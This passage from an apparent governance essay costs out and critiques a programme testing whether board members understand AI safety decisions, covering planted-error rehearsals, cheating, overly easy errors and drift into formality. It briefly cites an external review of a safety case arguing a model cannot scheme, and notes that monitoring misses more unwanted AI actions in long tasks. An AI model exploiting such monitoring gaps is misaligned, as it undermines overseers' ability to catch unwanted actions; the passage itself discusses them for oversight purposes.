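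Nine members would together spend 117 hours a year on the programme. Writing and checking three cases might take another 180 hours, the expert panels 120, the pilots 80, and running and marking the sessions 80, or about 580 in total. For comparison, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six people who each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing one published safety case. That is about four months of full-time work for one person, slightly more than this whole programme. The reviewers argue that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect developers who write their own safety cases, and a board that marked its own understanding would have the same problem.

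A company that can't do all of this should keep the recorded views and the defences. They take four hours of each member's time and need no invented cases.

### How the programme fails

Members can raise their scores by telling one another about the planted errors. Suppose a member normally finds 40% of the errors, but a colleague who took the rehearsal earlier reveals half of them. The member will find that half, plus 40% of the rest, and score about 70%. Holding the rehearsal at the same time for everyone prevents most of this.

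The designers can also put different errors in different copies. Suppose Ada's copy wrongly lists only 34 of the 500 unwanted actions as occurring in long tasks, while Ben's gives the correct figure of 100. If Ben marks his figure as wrong and describes the error in Ada's copy, he has probably heard about her copy. A single answer like this could be honest confusion, so the designers should talk with Ben rather than accuse him.

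Coaching can improve someone's understanding of a decision, which is the programme's aim. For example, Ada might explain to Ben before a vote why monitoring misses more in long tasks. The changed assumptions help distinguish this from passing on answers, because Ben can use the explanation to answer a question Ada never saw.

Planted errors that are too easy are harder to notice, because this can happen without anyone cheating. The people who plant the errors may want the board to do well, particularly if they work for the company, and obvious errors take less time to write. Suppose that a careless reader has a 95% chance of finding each of six obvious errors in a year, and a 10% chance of finding each of two hard ones. That reader will find about six of the eight on average, and almost never as few as the three that would lead to an interview, so the board will appear to have no careless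 readers.

To prevent this, the designers can give each draft to two employees for five minutes and discard any error that both of them find. They should also report hits separately for wrong figures, faulty inferences and omissions.

The programme can also turn into a formality. Barrett and colleagues warn against treating a Personal Understanding Statement as a "signing off" step at the end of a decision. This could happen gradually as staff schedule the defence for the week after the release because the calendar is full, the challenger reuses last year's questions, and the raters learn that a verdict of "insufficient" causes trouble for everyone. The board would still have a complete set of scores, but they would no longer affect anything.

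Governments have run serious exercises and then failed to act on the results. Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, led to 22 recommendations. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed only eight. The board should therefore name someone to carry out each recommendation, and ask every year whether any result changed a brief, a limit or the date of a release.

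A written list of what a board member did not understand would be useful to anyone suing the company, so the company's lawyers may advise members to admit only harmless gaps. But keeping no list would not protect the public. The board can limit the record of each defence to the misunderstanding and how staff resolved it, which at least shows that someone dealt with it. Some members will still be less candid, which will make their lists less useful.

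An inexpensive annual check can expose several of these failures. The designers can add another decoy to the transcripts, a defence by an employee who has read only the AI's recommendation. If the raters judge that employee's understanding sufficient, the board should stop relying on the defence scores until the designers have rewritten the questions.
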